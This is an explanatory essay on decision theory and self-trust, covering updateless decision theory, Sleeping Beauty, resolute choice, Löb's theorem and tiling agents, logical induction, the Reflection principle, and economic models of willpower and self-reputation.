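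Omega copies an agent and labels the copies 1 and 2. Each copy learns its own label and picks A or B without talking to the other. Both win a prize if they pick different letters, and otherwise neither wins anything. There are four possible mappings from labels to letters.

| Copy 1 picks | Copy 2 picks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | No prize |
| A | B | Both win |
| B | A | Both win |
| B | B | No prize |

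Under UDT 1.0, copy 1 estimates the chance of winning the prize if the algorithm returns A on input 1. That depends on what the algorithm returns on input 2, which copy 1 can't determine. If it thinks each letter is equally likely, A and B each give it an even chance of winning, so it has to break a tie, and so does copy 2. If they both break it alphabetically, they both pick A and lose. If each tosses a coin, they win half the time.

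Dai's corrected version, UDT 1.1, has each copy set its label aside and compare the four mappings. Two of them lead to a win, so the copies must still break a tie, but both now choose between the same two mappings, and any fixed rule gives them the same answer. If they use alphabetical order, for instance, both pick "1 takes A, 2 takes B". Each copy then looks at its label and takes the option the mapping assigns to it, so they win every time.

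Some defenders of UDT 1.0 replied that one can build an agent whose mathematical intuition happens to assign probability 1 to the other copy picking a different letter. Such an agent wins without considering whole mappings. Critics called this cheating, because whoever builds the agent has worked out the answer and written it into M. The agent needs a general method that would find the answer even in games its builder never thought about.

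Separate choices can also go wrong when there is an obvious best outcome. In LessWrong's example, someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice between $10 and $20. The agent gets nothing if it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. Suppose the agent assigns probability q to its counterfactual self choosing $20, and treats that choice as independent of its own. Choosing $20 is then worth 20q and choosing $10 is worth 10(1 − q), so a UDT 1.0 agent takes the $10 if q is below one third. Its counterfactual self has the same prior and also takes the $10, so their low estimate of q turns out to be accurate. A UDT 1.1 agent compares the policies directly and takes $20. For the same reason, it would never get stuck choosing 1 each day when it could choose 2.

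But comparing whole policies quickly becomes impossible. In the example with three options a day, a policy for the eleventh day alone has to assign an option to each of 59,049 histories. That allows 3^59,049 policies, a number with more than 28,000 digits. A real agent could search only a small fraction of them. Its instances may also have different amounts of time and memory, so they might search different policies and settle on different ones. One suggested remedy is to let the output of a smaller procedure, which all the instances know and can run, guide their actions. They would then coordinate only on what that procedure could work out.

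### Copies that cannot remember a commitment

*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) applies similar reasoning to an agent that does not know which of its instances it is. Its main example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and someone tosses a fair coin. Either way, she wakes on Monday without learning what day it is. If the coin landed heads, she never wakes again. If it landed tails, she takes a drug that erases her memory of Monday and wakes on Tuesday, again without learning the day.

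Philosophers disagree about what probability Beauty should assign to tails when she wakes. "Halfers" say 1/2, because she already knew she would wake and so has learned nothing. "Thirders" say 2/3, because two of the three possible awakenings follow tails. Armstrong leaves this question aside and asks what she should do. He assumes that an agent can commit its later selves to a decision if they remember the commitment and share its preferences. Beauty can therefore commit on Sunday to what she will do on Monday and Tuesday, but she cannot commit on Monday to what she will do on Tuesday, because by then she will have forgotten the commitment.

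To see how this settles a decision, suppose that at each awakening Beauty can pay x for a ticket that is worth £1 if the coin landed tails. Sunday's Beauty considers the policy of always buying. After heads she buys once and loses x. After tails she buys twice and gains 2(1 − x) in total. If she wants the largest total, the policy is worth

½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 1.5x,

so she should buy at any price below 67p. If she cares about the average across her awakenings, it is worth ½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x, and she should stop at 50p. An observer might conclude that the first Beauty was a thirder and the second a halfer. But they agree about the coin, and differ only in how they count the welfare of their other selves.

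The result therefore depends on what the copies want for each other. Armstrong notes that identical copies can still be at odds, like two nationalists who both believe "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries. If each awakened Beauty cares only about herself, each thinks "everything to me" and wants a different outcome. A shared prior is then not enough to give them a policy they all consider best. The case for updateless choice also requires a shared utility function, so it does not settle the conflict between the hyperbolic agent's day-0 and day-10 selves. They value the same two rewards differently, so the day-10 self could return to its prior beliefs and still take the smaller reward by using its own discount weights.

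Armstrong does not think Beauty needs to have actually made the commitment. Under his second principle, two problems call for the same decision if they have the same agents, choices, consequences and probabilities. So a Beauty who has also forgotten Sunday should act as she would if she remembered it. The principle extends to the "incubator" version, in which there is no Sunday and a machine creates one person after heads and two after tails.

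For agents that are similar but not identical, Armstrong relies on what he calls self-confirming linkings. A self-confirming linking is a belief about how two agents' decisions are related that is true if both agents hold it. For example, if two agents each believe "the other will buy if and only if I do", and act on it, they will both be right. Armstrong describes the resulting theory as the version of UDT that applies to problems of this kind. He claims that agents who follow it make certain gains, but not that it is the ideal theory of rational choice.

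### Resolute choice

Philosophers had a related idea well before 2009. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen contrasted three ways of handling a plan that one will later want to drop. A naive chooser adopts the plan that looks best without asking whether he will follow it. A sophisticated chooser, like Strotz's consistent planner, adopts only plans that he predicts he will follow. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and then follows it because he has adopted it, so a resolute Ulysses could sail past the sirens without being tied to the mast.

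McClennen defends resolute choice on practical grounds. A sophisticated chooser must either use resources to bind itself in advance or settle for a worse plan, while a resolute chooser avoids both. Philosophers who have studied his work disagree about what resoluteness involves. Some passages suggest that agents can bind themselves by an act of will, while others suggest that having made a plan changes what an agent has reason to do, so that no binding is needed.

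In McClennen's theory, a resolute chooser follows a plan it has already made. If Omega explains its offer only after the coin lands tails, a person who never considered such an offer has no plan to follow, and so no clear reason under the theory to pay. An updateless agent pays anyway, because it follows the plan it would have made if it had considered the offer in advance. Updateless choice therefore applies to more cases, but it requires the agent to follow a plan it never made.

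An agent can keep all its plans and still fail the reflective test. A sophisticated chooser who knows that Omega will toss the coin tomorrow expects to refuse on tails and does refuse, so he breaks no plan. Yet he would gladly modify himself today into someone who pays. In the terms of *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, paying is choosable for him, but he cannot rationally carry it out. Resolute and updateless choosers can, because they judge the later choice by a different standard of rationality.

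### Which facts the agent should use

Martín Soto argues that an updateless agent faces an unavoidable trade-off. If it lets its actions depend on a fact, it can use that fact, but it stops coordinating with the selves it would have been if the fact had been different. Soto was responding to the claim that highly intelligent AI systems would avoid conflict with one another simply because they would be updateless.

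He illustrates this with the trillionth digit of pi. Suppose Omega uses that digit instead of a coin, with odd counting as tails and even as heads, and that it did not pick the digit because it already knew the answer. An agent that has not calculated the digit gives each case a probability of a half and wants to be disposed to pay. If it calculates the digit, finds it odd and acts on that result, it will keep its money. So it seems to have a reason not to do the calculation. In an ordinary decision, by contrast, standard theorems on the value of information say that an agent never expects to lose by learning something for free. The agent may also need the digit for something else, and mathematics is too useful to avoid.

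Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent doesn't have to stay ignorant unless someone punishes it for knowing things. For such an agent, learning means responding to new information as its past self would have wanted. It can calculate the digit, tell a quiz-show host what it is, and still pay Omega.

This reply is right about an ideal agent. An agent that knows the digit can always act as if it didn't, so it can follow any policy open to an ignorant agent. Its best policy must therefore be at least as good as the ignorant agent's, judged by the same prior. Soto accepted the point and said his picture of an agent "scared" of information had been something of a caricature. He had himself observed that an agent that foresaw both the quiz show and Omega could plan to use the digit in one and ignore it in the other.

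His objection still applies in a different form. A bounded agent cannot foresee every use of every fact, so it has to decide in general terms which facts its actions may depend on. Learning everything before making this decision would not help, because if the decision depends on what the agent has learned, the agent has already updated, and if it does not, the learning made no difference. The agent therefore has to decide using the beliefs it starts with, which may be poor.

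The policy an agent chooses also depends on its prior. Suppose Omega uses the tenth decimal digit of pi, which is 5. An agent whose prior includes this fact gives the odd case a probability of 1, so it refuses to pay, since paying would be a certain loss. An agent whose prior leaves the digit open pays. Both follow the rule of choosing by the prior, but that rule does not specify what knowledge the prior should include. Soto reports that his work with Demski also left this question open.

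He thinks the trade-off matters most when agents deal with one another, as in the game of Chicken. Suppose two drivers each get 2 if both swerve and lose 10 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0 and the other gets 4. A driver who waits to see what the other does, and swerves if necessary, will never crash, but anyone who knows this can drive straight at him. Committing early may therefore be better. If a driver thinks the other will swerve with probability p, the expected value of going straight is 4p − 10(1 − p) and that of swerving is 2p, so going straight is better if p is above 5/6. Two drivers who each put p at 0.9 will both commit to going straight and crash. Each chose the best policy according to his own prior, but learning more about the other before committing might have prevented the crash.

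This part of the argument applies less to a single agent's selves. The drivers crash because they want different things and start with separate, mistaken beliefs about each other. Selves at different times that share a prior and a utility function have no such conflict, but they can still all do badly if the prior is wrong. For example, an agent that fixed its policy after three seconds' thought would bind all its later selves to what it had understood by then.

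Several people have proposed compromises, such as an agent that updates on its own calculations but not on what it observes. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking, and it would lose only in cases like the one with pi, which may be rare. Soto doubts that there is a sharp line between calculation and observation, and points out that other agents might draw it elsewhere. Others reply that the difference is clear enough, because a mathematical question has only one possible answer, which enough computing power would reveal.

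Another proposal, "open-minded updatelessness", lets an agent that thinks of a new possibility choose its policy again as though it had known of that possibility from the start. This would help real agents, whose lists of possible events have gaps. Soto regards it as a careful way of managing the trade-off, while some who favour it think it may do more than that. He also mentions unpublished work suggesting that good updateless policies may be fairly easy to compute, provided that not too many facts do an agent more harm than good when it learns them. If so, most agents may lose little in practice, but they would have to judge that from their priors too.

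### Whether correlated reasoning is enough

Similar selves may be able to cooperate without choosing a policy in advance. An agent that follows evidential decision theory treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents choose. When it faces its own copy in a prisoner's dilemma, it expects the copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates. If this reasoning also works between an agent's selves, updateless choice may add little.

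Evidential reasoning does work in the variant where Omega asks for money whichever way the coin lands and rewards an agent that would have paid on the other result. An evidential agent that has seen tails will reason that if it pays now, it would probably also have paid on heads. It should pay if doing so raises that probability by more than one percentage point, since $100 is 1 per cent of $10,000. The agent's selves on heads and tails then both gain without using a prior.

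Relying on the correlation between selves, however strong it is, fails in Nesov's original problem because the self who has seen tails no longer counts the reward on heads. In Dai's problem, two copies win only if they choose different letters, so an agent that expects its copy to match its choice expects to lose whatever it picks. UDT 1.1 solves this by having both copies follow the same mapping from inputs to actions, which can give each copy a different letter.

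The tails self can find a reason to pay without ignoring the coin. Omega may predict the agent by simulating it seeing tails, so an agent that sees tails should wonder whether it is the simulation. If it gives this a probability s, paying gains $10,000 for the real agent with probability s and costs $100 with probability 1 − s, so paying is better if s is above 1/101. LessWrong's article notes that causal and evidential agents who reason like this can reach the same conclusion as UDT. But this argument depends on how Omega makes its predictions, and on whether a simulated self cares what happens to the real one.

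That last condition suggests to some decision theorists that the whole dispute is about preferences. They imagine that a person is copied at seven in the morning and the copies are sent to different cities, in one of which a bell will ring at eight. Before eight, neither copy knows where it is, and each cares equally about both, so neither minds which of them stubs a toe. The copy that hears the bell learns that it is in the city with the bell, but it also starts to care much more about which of them is hurt. On this view, someone who still cares about what happens to people in outcomes that did not occur will pay Omega, someone who doesn't will refuse, and neither is reasoning badly. This fits Armstrong's finding that Beauty's decision depends on how she values her other selves. But an agent whose concern shifts is still not reflectively consistent, because it would have paid beforehand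 to prevent the shift.

### Keeping faith with a past self

One can also endorse how updateless agents act but deny that decision theory recommends it. Nearly everyone agrees that it can be good to commit in advance. A person might therefore make a single general resolution to do whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. They can later pay Omega without claiming that paying is the rational choice. They pay out of loyalty to the earlier self who made the resolution, much as someone gets up early because they told themselves the night before that they would.

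This reading is most attractive in cases where updateless choice looks absurd. In a later version of an example by the philosopher William MacAskill, a predictor has left two transparent boxes. Taking the right-hand box covers the room in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. The left-hand box is empty if the predictor expected the person to take it, and otherwise contains a bomb that will burn them to death. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. The person sees the bomb. Judged by the prior, a policy of taking the left-hand box avoids the cleaning at a tiny risk of death, so it is better unless death is more than about a trillion trillion times as bad as the cleaning. An updateless agent therefore takes the left-hand box and burns to death. Many philosophers think this refutes any theory on which the choice is rational. Someone who describes the choice as a terrible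 case of keeping one's word can agree that it is irrational and still think it was worth becoming a person who would make it.

But two people who both promise to do whatever it would have been good to commit to may be promising different things, because decision theorists disagree about which commitments are good. According to LessWrong's article, a causal agent will commit to paying Omega only before Omega makes the copy that it uses for prediction, as in the prisoner's dilemma against a copy. Once the copy exists, the agent will decline, even if the coin has not landed. An evidential agent will commit at any time before it sees the result.

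An agent also doesn't always have a past commitment to keep. Someone who never made such a resolution, and who hears Omega's offer only after the coin lands tails, can be loyal only to a promise they would have made. The copies in Armstrong's incubator have no past at all. If they want the largest total, they still do better by all buying the ticket at 60p than by all refusing it, although none of them promised to buy it.

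## Trusting later selves through proof or track record

An agent that can't search every policy has to leave some choices to its later selves, and it will do so willingly only if it has reason to think they will choose well. Dean had no such reason, so he stayed up late to work. A program might prove from its own source code that its successors will serve its goals. People can't read their own source code, but they can use their past behavior as evidence of how they will choose later.

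### Relying on choices one cannot predict

Vingean reflection means trusting a later self to pursue one's goals intelligently without being able to predict exactly what it will do. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone visiting a new city, who might plan the drive beforehand but not every step they will take. It is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who observed that an author cannot say precisely what a much cleverer character would do.

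Suppose two roads lead to the city, and each will independently take 20 or 40 minutes with equal probability, depending on the traffic. If the agent chooses a road today, it expects to drive for 30 minutes. If tomorrow's self checks the traffic and takes the faster road, the drive takes 40 minutes only when both roads are slow, which happens a quarter of the time. The expected time is then 25 minutes, even though today's self doesn't know which road tomorrow's self will take. If tomorrow's self picks the slower road with probability e whenever the roads differ, the expected time is 25 + 10e minutes, so leaving the choice open is still better as long as e is below a half.

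Standard decision theory avoids this problem by assuming that agents are logically omniscient, meaning they know everything that follows from what they know. If such an agent knows that its later self will be rational, it can deduce what that self will do in every situation. But a real agent can't do this. A chess program that could predict every move of a stronger program would already play as well. An agent that expects to become more capable therefore has to judge its later selves by more general features, such as their goals and how they reason, rather than by their individual choices.

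### Why a formal system cannot vouch for itself

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in 2013 using an agent with a goal G and a formal system T. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference. The agent takes an action only if it can prove in T that the action achieves G. It is deciding whether to build a successor that follows the same rule.

The agent does not know which action b its successor will choose, but it knows that the successor will take b only if T proves that b achieves G. To conclude that b really will achieve G, the agent also needs to know that what T proves is true. This looks like a small step, since the agent already relies on T for its own decisions. But a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 blocks it. Write □P for "T proves P". Löb's theorem then states that, for any sentence P,

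if T proves (□P → P), then T proves P.

In other words, unless T can already prove P, it can't show that a proof of P would be reliable. If T could show that a proof of any sentence would be reliable, it would prove "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", so by Löb's theorem it would prove that 0 = 1. A system that could do this would therefore be inconsistent, and an inconsistent system proves everything, including that every action achieves G.

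The proof of the theorem uses a sentence L that amounts to "if T proves L, then P". Suppose T proves that if it proves P, then P is true. The following argument can then be carried out within T. If T proves L, it also proves that it proves L, because checking a proof is mechanical. Combining this with L gives a proof of P, so P is true by assumption. This shows that if T proves L, then P. That statement is L, so T has proved L, and P follows.

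Löb's theorem can also mislead an agent about its own present choice. In an example that Demski and Garrabrant describe, an agent can take $5 or $10. It first searches for a proof of what it would get from each option, and takes the $5 if it finds a proof that this pays more. Otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing". If the agent found a proof of P, it would take the $5 and not the $10. Both halves of P would then be true, the second because an "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false. So if P is provable, it is true. The agent can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P. Given enough time to search, it always takes the $5.

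An agent can get around the obstacle to trust by reasoning in a stronger formal system than its successor does. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic. T₁ is T₀ with added axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same axioms about T₁, and so on. The axioms added at each step cover only the system below, which Löb's theorem allows. An agent that reasons in T₃ can approve a successor that reasons in T₂, which can approve one in T₁, and so on down to T₀. An agent that reasons in T₀ cannot approve any successor this way, so starting with T₁₀₀ allows only a hundred replacements. Each successor can also prove less than the one before it, although the agent presumably wanted its successors to be more capable.

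Suppose the agent avoids this by letting every instance trust the next, without end. It wants someone to press a button, on any day. Today's instance may leave the button alone if it is sure that someone will press it later. It is sure of this because it trusts tomorrow's instance, which also acts only when it is sure that someone will press the button. So today's instance does nothing, and tomorrow's instance reasons in the same way about the day after. Nobody ever presses the button, but the instances never run into a contradiction, because on any given day someone might still press it later. This is the procrastination paradox. The descending chain of systems avoids it, because the T₀ instance can't pass the job on and must press the button itself.

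Demski and Garrabrant conclude that a theory of self-trust has to avoid both of these failures, which leaves little room. An agent that trusts its later selves because it trusts its own proofs is inconsistent, and one that trusts them for no reason may put things off forever. By 2019, the positive results covered only limited kinds of agent, such as satisficers.

### From proof to probability

In 2013, Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem does not hold for agents that reason with probabilities. An agent that is 99 per cent sure of its successor's competence may be able to delegate without proving that the successor is always right. But the agent needs sensible probabilities for mathematical facts it hasn't worked out yet, including facts about what its own program will do.

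In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed logical induction, a way to assign such probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) explains that it relaxes the usual test of rational belief. An agent fails the usual test if a bookmaker can offer it a Dutch book, a set of bets that it would accept although together they guarantee a loss. The bookmaker is allowed to know every logical consequence of the agent's beliefs, so any agent that hasn't worked out all of those consequences will fail. Logical induction requires only that the agent not be easy to exploit, where "easy" depends on how complex the bookmaker's strategy is and how much computing it needs.

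Suppose the agent has to bet on distant digits of pi that it has no time to calculate. If it kept giving odd digits a probability of 0.7, a bookmaker could win money with the simple strategy of always betting on even. A logical inductor would learn to assign odd digits a probability of about 0.5. It also comes to expect that, on average, its probability for a sentence will be the same after more thought. It therefore has a kind of self-trust, since it treats its later beliefs as better informed than its present ones without having to prove any of them.

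These guarantees apply only in the long run. Early on, the agent's beliefs can be almost anything, because it has not had time to make them fit together. This is particularly bad for an updateless agent, which judges every policy by its earliest beliefs.

Demski and colleagues argue that an updateless agent should still use what it learns later unless it has a reason not to. They illustrate this with a version of Nesov's problem. Omega tosses a coin, asks the agent for $10 on heads, and on tails pays it $100 if it would have paid on heads. The coin may be biased, and the agent knows only that every bias is equally likely, but it can watch some practice tosses first. If, on tails, Omega considers only what the agent would have done after those same practice tosses, the best policy is to estimate the probability of heads from them and pay if that probability is below 10/11. But if Omega averages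 over every series of practice tosses the agent might have seen, the best policy is to ignore them and always pay, because on average the coin is fair. Extending this reasoning to beliefs that change through thought alone is harder, because it isn't clear what counts as an observation.

### Trust between moments

*Understanding Trust* treats trust as a relation between agent-moments, another name for temporal instances. One agent-moment trusts another if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify the other. This depends on which modifications are available. Someone might see no way to improve how they will behave tomorrow by leaving themselves a note, but still want to change it if they could take a pill against tiredness. A set of properties "tiles" if earlier moments trust later ones even when the available modifications could remove those properties. The term comes from identical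 tiles covering a floor.

Trust in this sense can be mistaken, like the naive Ulysses's trust that he will sail past the sirens.

Demski and colleagues note that the two moments need not belong to the same agent, and this gives the idea four applications:

- Between an AI system and its later versions, it concerns whether safety properties would last. One method, quantilisation, has a system choose at random from the best 1 per cent, say, of a trusted range of actions, so that it does not push a flawed goal to extremes. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that this would tile, because the system has no special reason to build successors that choose in the same way.
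- Between agents in general, it amounts to using reflective consistency as a test of rationality.
- When a person is deciding whether to trust an AI system, it becomes a form of the alignment problem. If people built the system as proposed, would they have reason to wish they had built it differently?
- When an AI system trusts people, it will not want to interfere with someone who comes to modify it or shut it down. Researchers call this corrigibility.

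The paper then sketches proofs that updateless agents would choose not to modify themselves. In the argument for UDT 1.1, a robot could solder in a circuit that makes it turn left tomorrow, or it could make the same movements without changing its circuitry and turn left tomorrow anyway. If rewards depend only on behaviour, the two policies are worth the same, so the robot gains nothing by modifying itself. This result is weak because a single calculation fixes all the robot's actions, and the robot never has to rely on a separate decision by its later self.

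UDT 1.0 chooses each action separately, so today's self has a later choice to trust. Suppose a modification today would force tomorrow's self to turn left. Under a similar fairness assumption, this is worth the same as performing the same outward actions today without making the modification, and having tomorrow's self turn left by choice. That can be worth no more than the best possible pair of actions for the two days. Today's self knows that tomorrow's will follow UDT 1.0, and assumes that the action UDT 1.0 selects will be the best match for its own. It therefore expects to do at least as well by leaving tomorrow's self alone, without needing to know which way that self will turn.

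The result depends heavily on its assumptions. One rules out cases like the coin example in which a UDT 1.0 agent takes $10 because it doubts that its counterfactual self would take $20. Another requires today's self to value tomorrow's best action as accurately as if it already knew which action that was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The proof also allows each modification to change only one later response. Demski and colleagues expect to relax this limit but not to remove it, because an agent can never observe all the consequences of a permanent change to itself and so can't fully learn whether the change was good. They present the results as preliminary and say that such theorems are a long way from giving practical advice.

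### Foreseeing that one will be misled

A logical inductor's attitude to its later beliefs resembles a principle that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984, called Reflection. Let Cr₀(A) be the probability an agent gives to A now, and Cr₁(A) the probability it will give later. Reflection requires that

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r.

An agent that obeys this principle treats its later self as an expert. If it learns that it will be 80 per cent sure of rain tomorrow, it should be 80 per cent sure now.

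*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs, 2009) examines cases where following Reflection is a mistake. Suppose you are about to take a drug that makes people 99 per cent sure they can fly by flapping their arms. Reflection requires you to be 99 per cent sure of it already, but taking the drug is no evidence that you can fly. In a subtler case, a magician called Persi will tell you how a fair coin landed. You are 90 per cent sure that he knows, and if he doesn't, he will guess. He is so eloquent that you will believe him completely either way. Your present self should therefore think that, if you end up certain of heads, the probability that the coin landed heads is only 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

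Briggs concludes that an agent must obey Reflection only if it is certain that it will update by conditionalisation on true evidence. Otherwise it should subtract its later self's expected overconfidence from that self's credence. In Persi's case, it should subtract 0.05. An agent that expects only small errors will still come close to obeying Reflection.

Van Fraassen defended Reflection with a Dutch book argument: an agent that violates the principle will accept bets that together are certain to lose money. Briggs replies that some Dutch books expose incoherence, while others expose only self-doubt. It is incoherent to believe both that it is raining and that it is not, but someone who suspects that some of their beliefs contradict each other is only doubting themselves, and may have good evidence for that doubt. An agent that violates Reflection because it expects to take the drug is also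 doubting itself, so its distrust of a later self need not be a fault. A coherent agent should trust its later selves only as far as it expects them to be reliable.

### Willpower as a bargain

To make Briggs's correction, an agent needs some idea of how it will behave, and people usually get this from how they have behaved before. Ainslie built his theory of willpower on this kind of self-prediction. He wanted to explain how people resist a temptation they still feel and could give in to, without locking the cupboard or distracting themselves. In his view, such a person treats each choice as a precedent. If they give in today, they will expect to give in next time too, so today's choice puts a whole series of later rewards at stake. Ainslie describes the resulting rules as promises to cooperate with one's own later states of mind. They hold as long as keeping them looks more valuable than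 breaking them.

The hyperbolic agent shows how this could work. Suppose it can have 10 units now or 25 in two days. It values the larger reward at 25/3, or about 8.3, so it takes the 10. Now suppose it will face the same choice four times, once every ten days, and expects to choose the same way each time. Always taking the smaller reward is worth

10 + 10/11 + 10/21 + 10/31 ≈ 11.7,

and always waiting is worth

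25/3 + 25/13 + 25/23 + 25/33 ≈ 12.1,

so it waits. The bargain is not always strong enough. If the larger reward were only 15, as in the earlier example, waiting all four times would be worth about 7.3, and the agent would still give in.

*Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) describes a 2001 experiment in which Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested whether people link their choices in this way. For each participant, the researchers found two sums of money such that the person preferred the smaller one today to the larger one in six days, but preferred the larger one when both were delayed by a further ten days. They then offered the immediate choice again, explaining that it would come up four more times at ten-day intervals and that participants could choose differently each time. A third switched to the larger sum. When the researchers suggested that today's choice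 was the best indication of later ones, 46 per cent switched, although the sample was too small to show that the suggestion made a difference. When participants had to choose once for the whole series, 84 per cent took the larger sums. Thinking about a series therefore helped some people to wait, but most still took the smaller sum when they could choose each time.

An obvious objection to the bargain is that a smoker can have one cigarette today and still resolve to quit tomorrow. Bénabou and Tirole thought Ainslie had not clearly explained why a lapse should make later lapses more likely, and they built their model to do so.

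### Reputation with oneself

In their model, people don't know how strong their will is until they experience a craving. Afterwards they can't remember how strong the craving felt, only whether they gave in, and they use this to infer what kind of person they are.

Suppose that each morning for two days, a smoker decides whether to try to abstain. Not trying is worth 1, and trying but giving in by the afternoon is worth 2. Holding out is worth 6, which is 10 in future health less 4 for the craving. In the morning, though, the temptation of an immediate cigarette makes not trying feel worth 4 instead of 1. The smoker will try only if they think there is at least an even chance that they are strong-willed and will hold out.

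In the afternoon, enduring the craving feels like a loss of 8.5 to a weak-willed smoker. Apart from the craving, holding out gains only 8 compared with giving in, so they would give in if there were no tomorrow. But if they remember the lapse tomorrow, they will conclude that they are weak-willed and won't try at all, so they will get 1 instead of 2. If they weight tomorrow's payoffs by 0.9, this loss of 0.9 outweighs the shortfall of 0.5, so a smoker who started out 60 per cent confident of being strong-willed holds out. On the second day they no longer have a reputation to protect, so they give in.

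This result depends on the smoker remembering the lapse. If the chance of remembering is only one half, the expected loss falls to 0.45 and the smoker gives in on the first day too. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that this is why it helps to write lapses down, as behaviour therapists ask patients to do, even though a diary doesn't take away any options.

The smoker's initial confidence also matters. A smoker who starts out only 40 per cent confident of being strong-willed would learn nothing from a day without a lapse if weak-willed people always held out. In equilibrium, a weak-willed smoker who is this confident holds out two thirds of the time. A day without a lapse therefore raises the smoker's confidence to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3) = 0.5, just enough to make trying again worthwhile. If strict parents had forced the smoker to abstain on the first day, success would have shown nothing about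 the smoker's will, and the smoker would not have tried on the second. In this model, binding a later self can therefore prevent it from showing that it can be trusted without being bound.

People also have to decide which lapses count. Bénabou and Tirole add days when resisting is unusually hard, such as when a host has made a special dessert. They assume that strong-willed people always resist on ordinary days and that weak-willed people never resist on hard ones. This leaves four possible rules.

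| Rule | Strong-willed person on a hard day | Weak-willed person on an ordinary day |
|---|---|---|
| Impulsive | Gives in | Gives in |
| Flexible | Gives in | Resists |
| Bright line | Resists | Resists |
| Compulsive | Resists | Gives in |

The flexible rule is often the best, but it works only if people can later tell a real exception from an excuse. If they can always persuade themselves that yesterday was a hard day, a lapse no longer damages their reputation enough to deter them. They may then do better with a rule that allows no exceptions. Under the compulsive rule, strong-willed people resist temptation even when resisting does them more harm than good, because they fear looking weak to themselves. Bénabou and Tirole see this pattern in misers, workaholics and anorexics.

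Some evidence fits the idea that people keep their own rules to protect their reputation with themselves. Ran Kivetz and Itamar Simonson offered people a choice of lottery prizes, and about a quarter preferred a luxury such as a massage or a gourmet meal to cash of equal or greater value. Those who chose the luxury explained that they would have spent the cash on something sensible like rent. When the alternative to cash was credit towards groceries, 92 per cent took the cash. This suggests that some people find their own rules too strict, but it does not show that concern for self-reputation enforces those rules. Bénabou and Tirole acknowledged that no study had tested this directly.

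### The day self and the night self

In 2025, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx modelled commitment as a repeated game between a day self and a night self. The day self makes commitments, and the night self has a reason to keep them because it wants the day self to continue to rely on it.

For example, suppose the day self decides each morning whether to rent a film for the evening. It would like the night self to enjoy the film and go to bed on time, but would rather rent nothing than have the night self stay up late. To the night self, an evening without a film is worth 1, watching the film and going to bed on time is worth 2, and staying up to watch more is worth 3. If the night self ever stays up, the day self stops renting films. Let γ be the weight the night self gives to each following night relative to the one before. Going to bed on time every night is worth 2/(1 − γ), and staying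 up tonight is worth 3 + γ/(1 − γ). The night self therefore goes to bed on time if γ is at least a half.

Neither self here is uncertain about what kind of person they are, as the smoker was. The bargain rests only on how each will respond to the other. Bénabou and Tirole had considered an endlessly repeated game of this type but rejected it, partly because such games have infinitely many equilibria and partly because the selves could renegotiate. After one late night, both selves would do better if the day self forgave the lapse and rented another film. A night self that foresees this has less reason to go to bed. The bargain also fails if both know which night will be the last. The night self will certainly stay up then, so the day self won't rent a film. The night before then becomes the last one that matters, and the same reasoning applies to it.

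The model also treats the night self as the same player every night, although each night has a new one. If Monday's night self cared only about Monday, it could stay up, and Tuesday's night self would go without a film. The threat works only if each night self cares about the next, so the model assumes part of the unity it is meant to explain.

### What each kind of trust requires

An agent that relies on proof has to know its own decision procedure accurately and be able to reason about it, so proof suits a program better than a person. Searching for a proof also takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, and a bounded agent may have to act before it finds one. But a proof can cover situations the agent has never met, which matters most for a change the agent can make only once, such as replacing itself with a much more capable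 successor.

Relying on a track record takes far less work than proving that a later self can be trusted. Bénabou and Tirole's smoker carries a single number from one day to the next, the probability of being strong-willed. But the smoker has to assume that tomorrow's self will have the same willpower as today's, and learns something only on days when they could have given in and would remember doing so. A good record is weak evidence about a successor that reasons differently or faces much greater temptations. Even a perfect record, such as a miser's record of saving, doesn't show that the agent's goals are worth pursuing.

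Neither a track record nor a proof gives an agent a reason to cooperate with its counterfactual selves. The smoker resists a cigarette because tomorrow's self would remember the lapse and act on it. When Omega's coin lands tails in Nesov's original problem, the self that would have seen heads never exists, so it cannot remember a refusal to pay. Later selves could remember it, but Nesov ruled out any further consequences of the agent's choice.

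Before the toss, a proof can help, because an agent that can prove its tails self would pay has no need to modify that self. After the toss, the tails self might be able to prove what the heads self would have done, but the proof gives it nothing in return for its $100. The agents in Demski and colleagues' theorems do pay, because UDT already evaluates each action by the beliefs they held before the toss. The theorems show that, under their assumptions, an agent with this rule would keep it, but they give no reason for an agent that updates to adopt the rule once it has seen tails.

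## A common identity or self-model

When a recovering alcoholic refuses a drink at a party, it is probably because she sees herself as someone who doesn't drink, and having one would make her doubt her whole idea of who she is. She could instead refuse because of what a lapse would lead her later selves to expect, as in Ainslie's bargain, but few people in her position seem to do that calculation.

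The LessWrong post that modelled self-distrusting agents treats cases like hers as a clue to how selves coordinate. An instance can ask what an agent like itself does in this situation and do that, so it may not need to predict what each of the others will do.

An agent's self-model is its representation of what it is and how it behaves. Its identity is the part of the self-model that it treats as binding on all its instances. For example, a recovering alcoholic may believe both that she is bad at chess and that she doesn't drink. Only the second belief is part of her identity, so having a drink would feel like a betrayal, while winning a game of chess would just surprise her.

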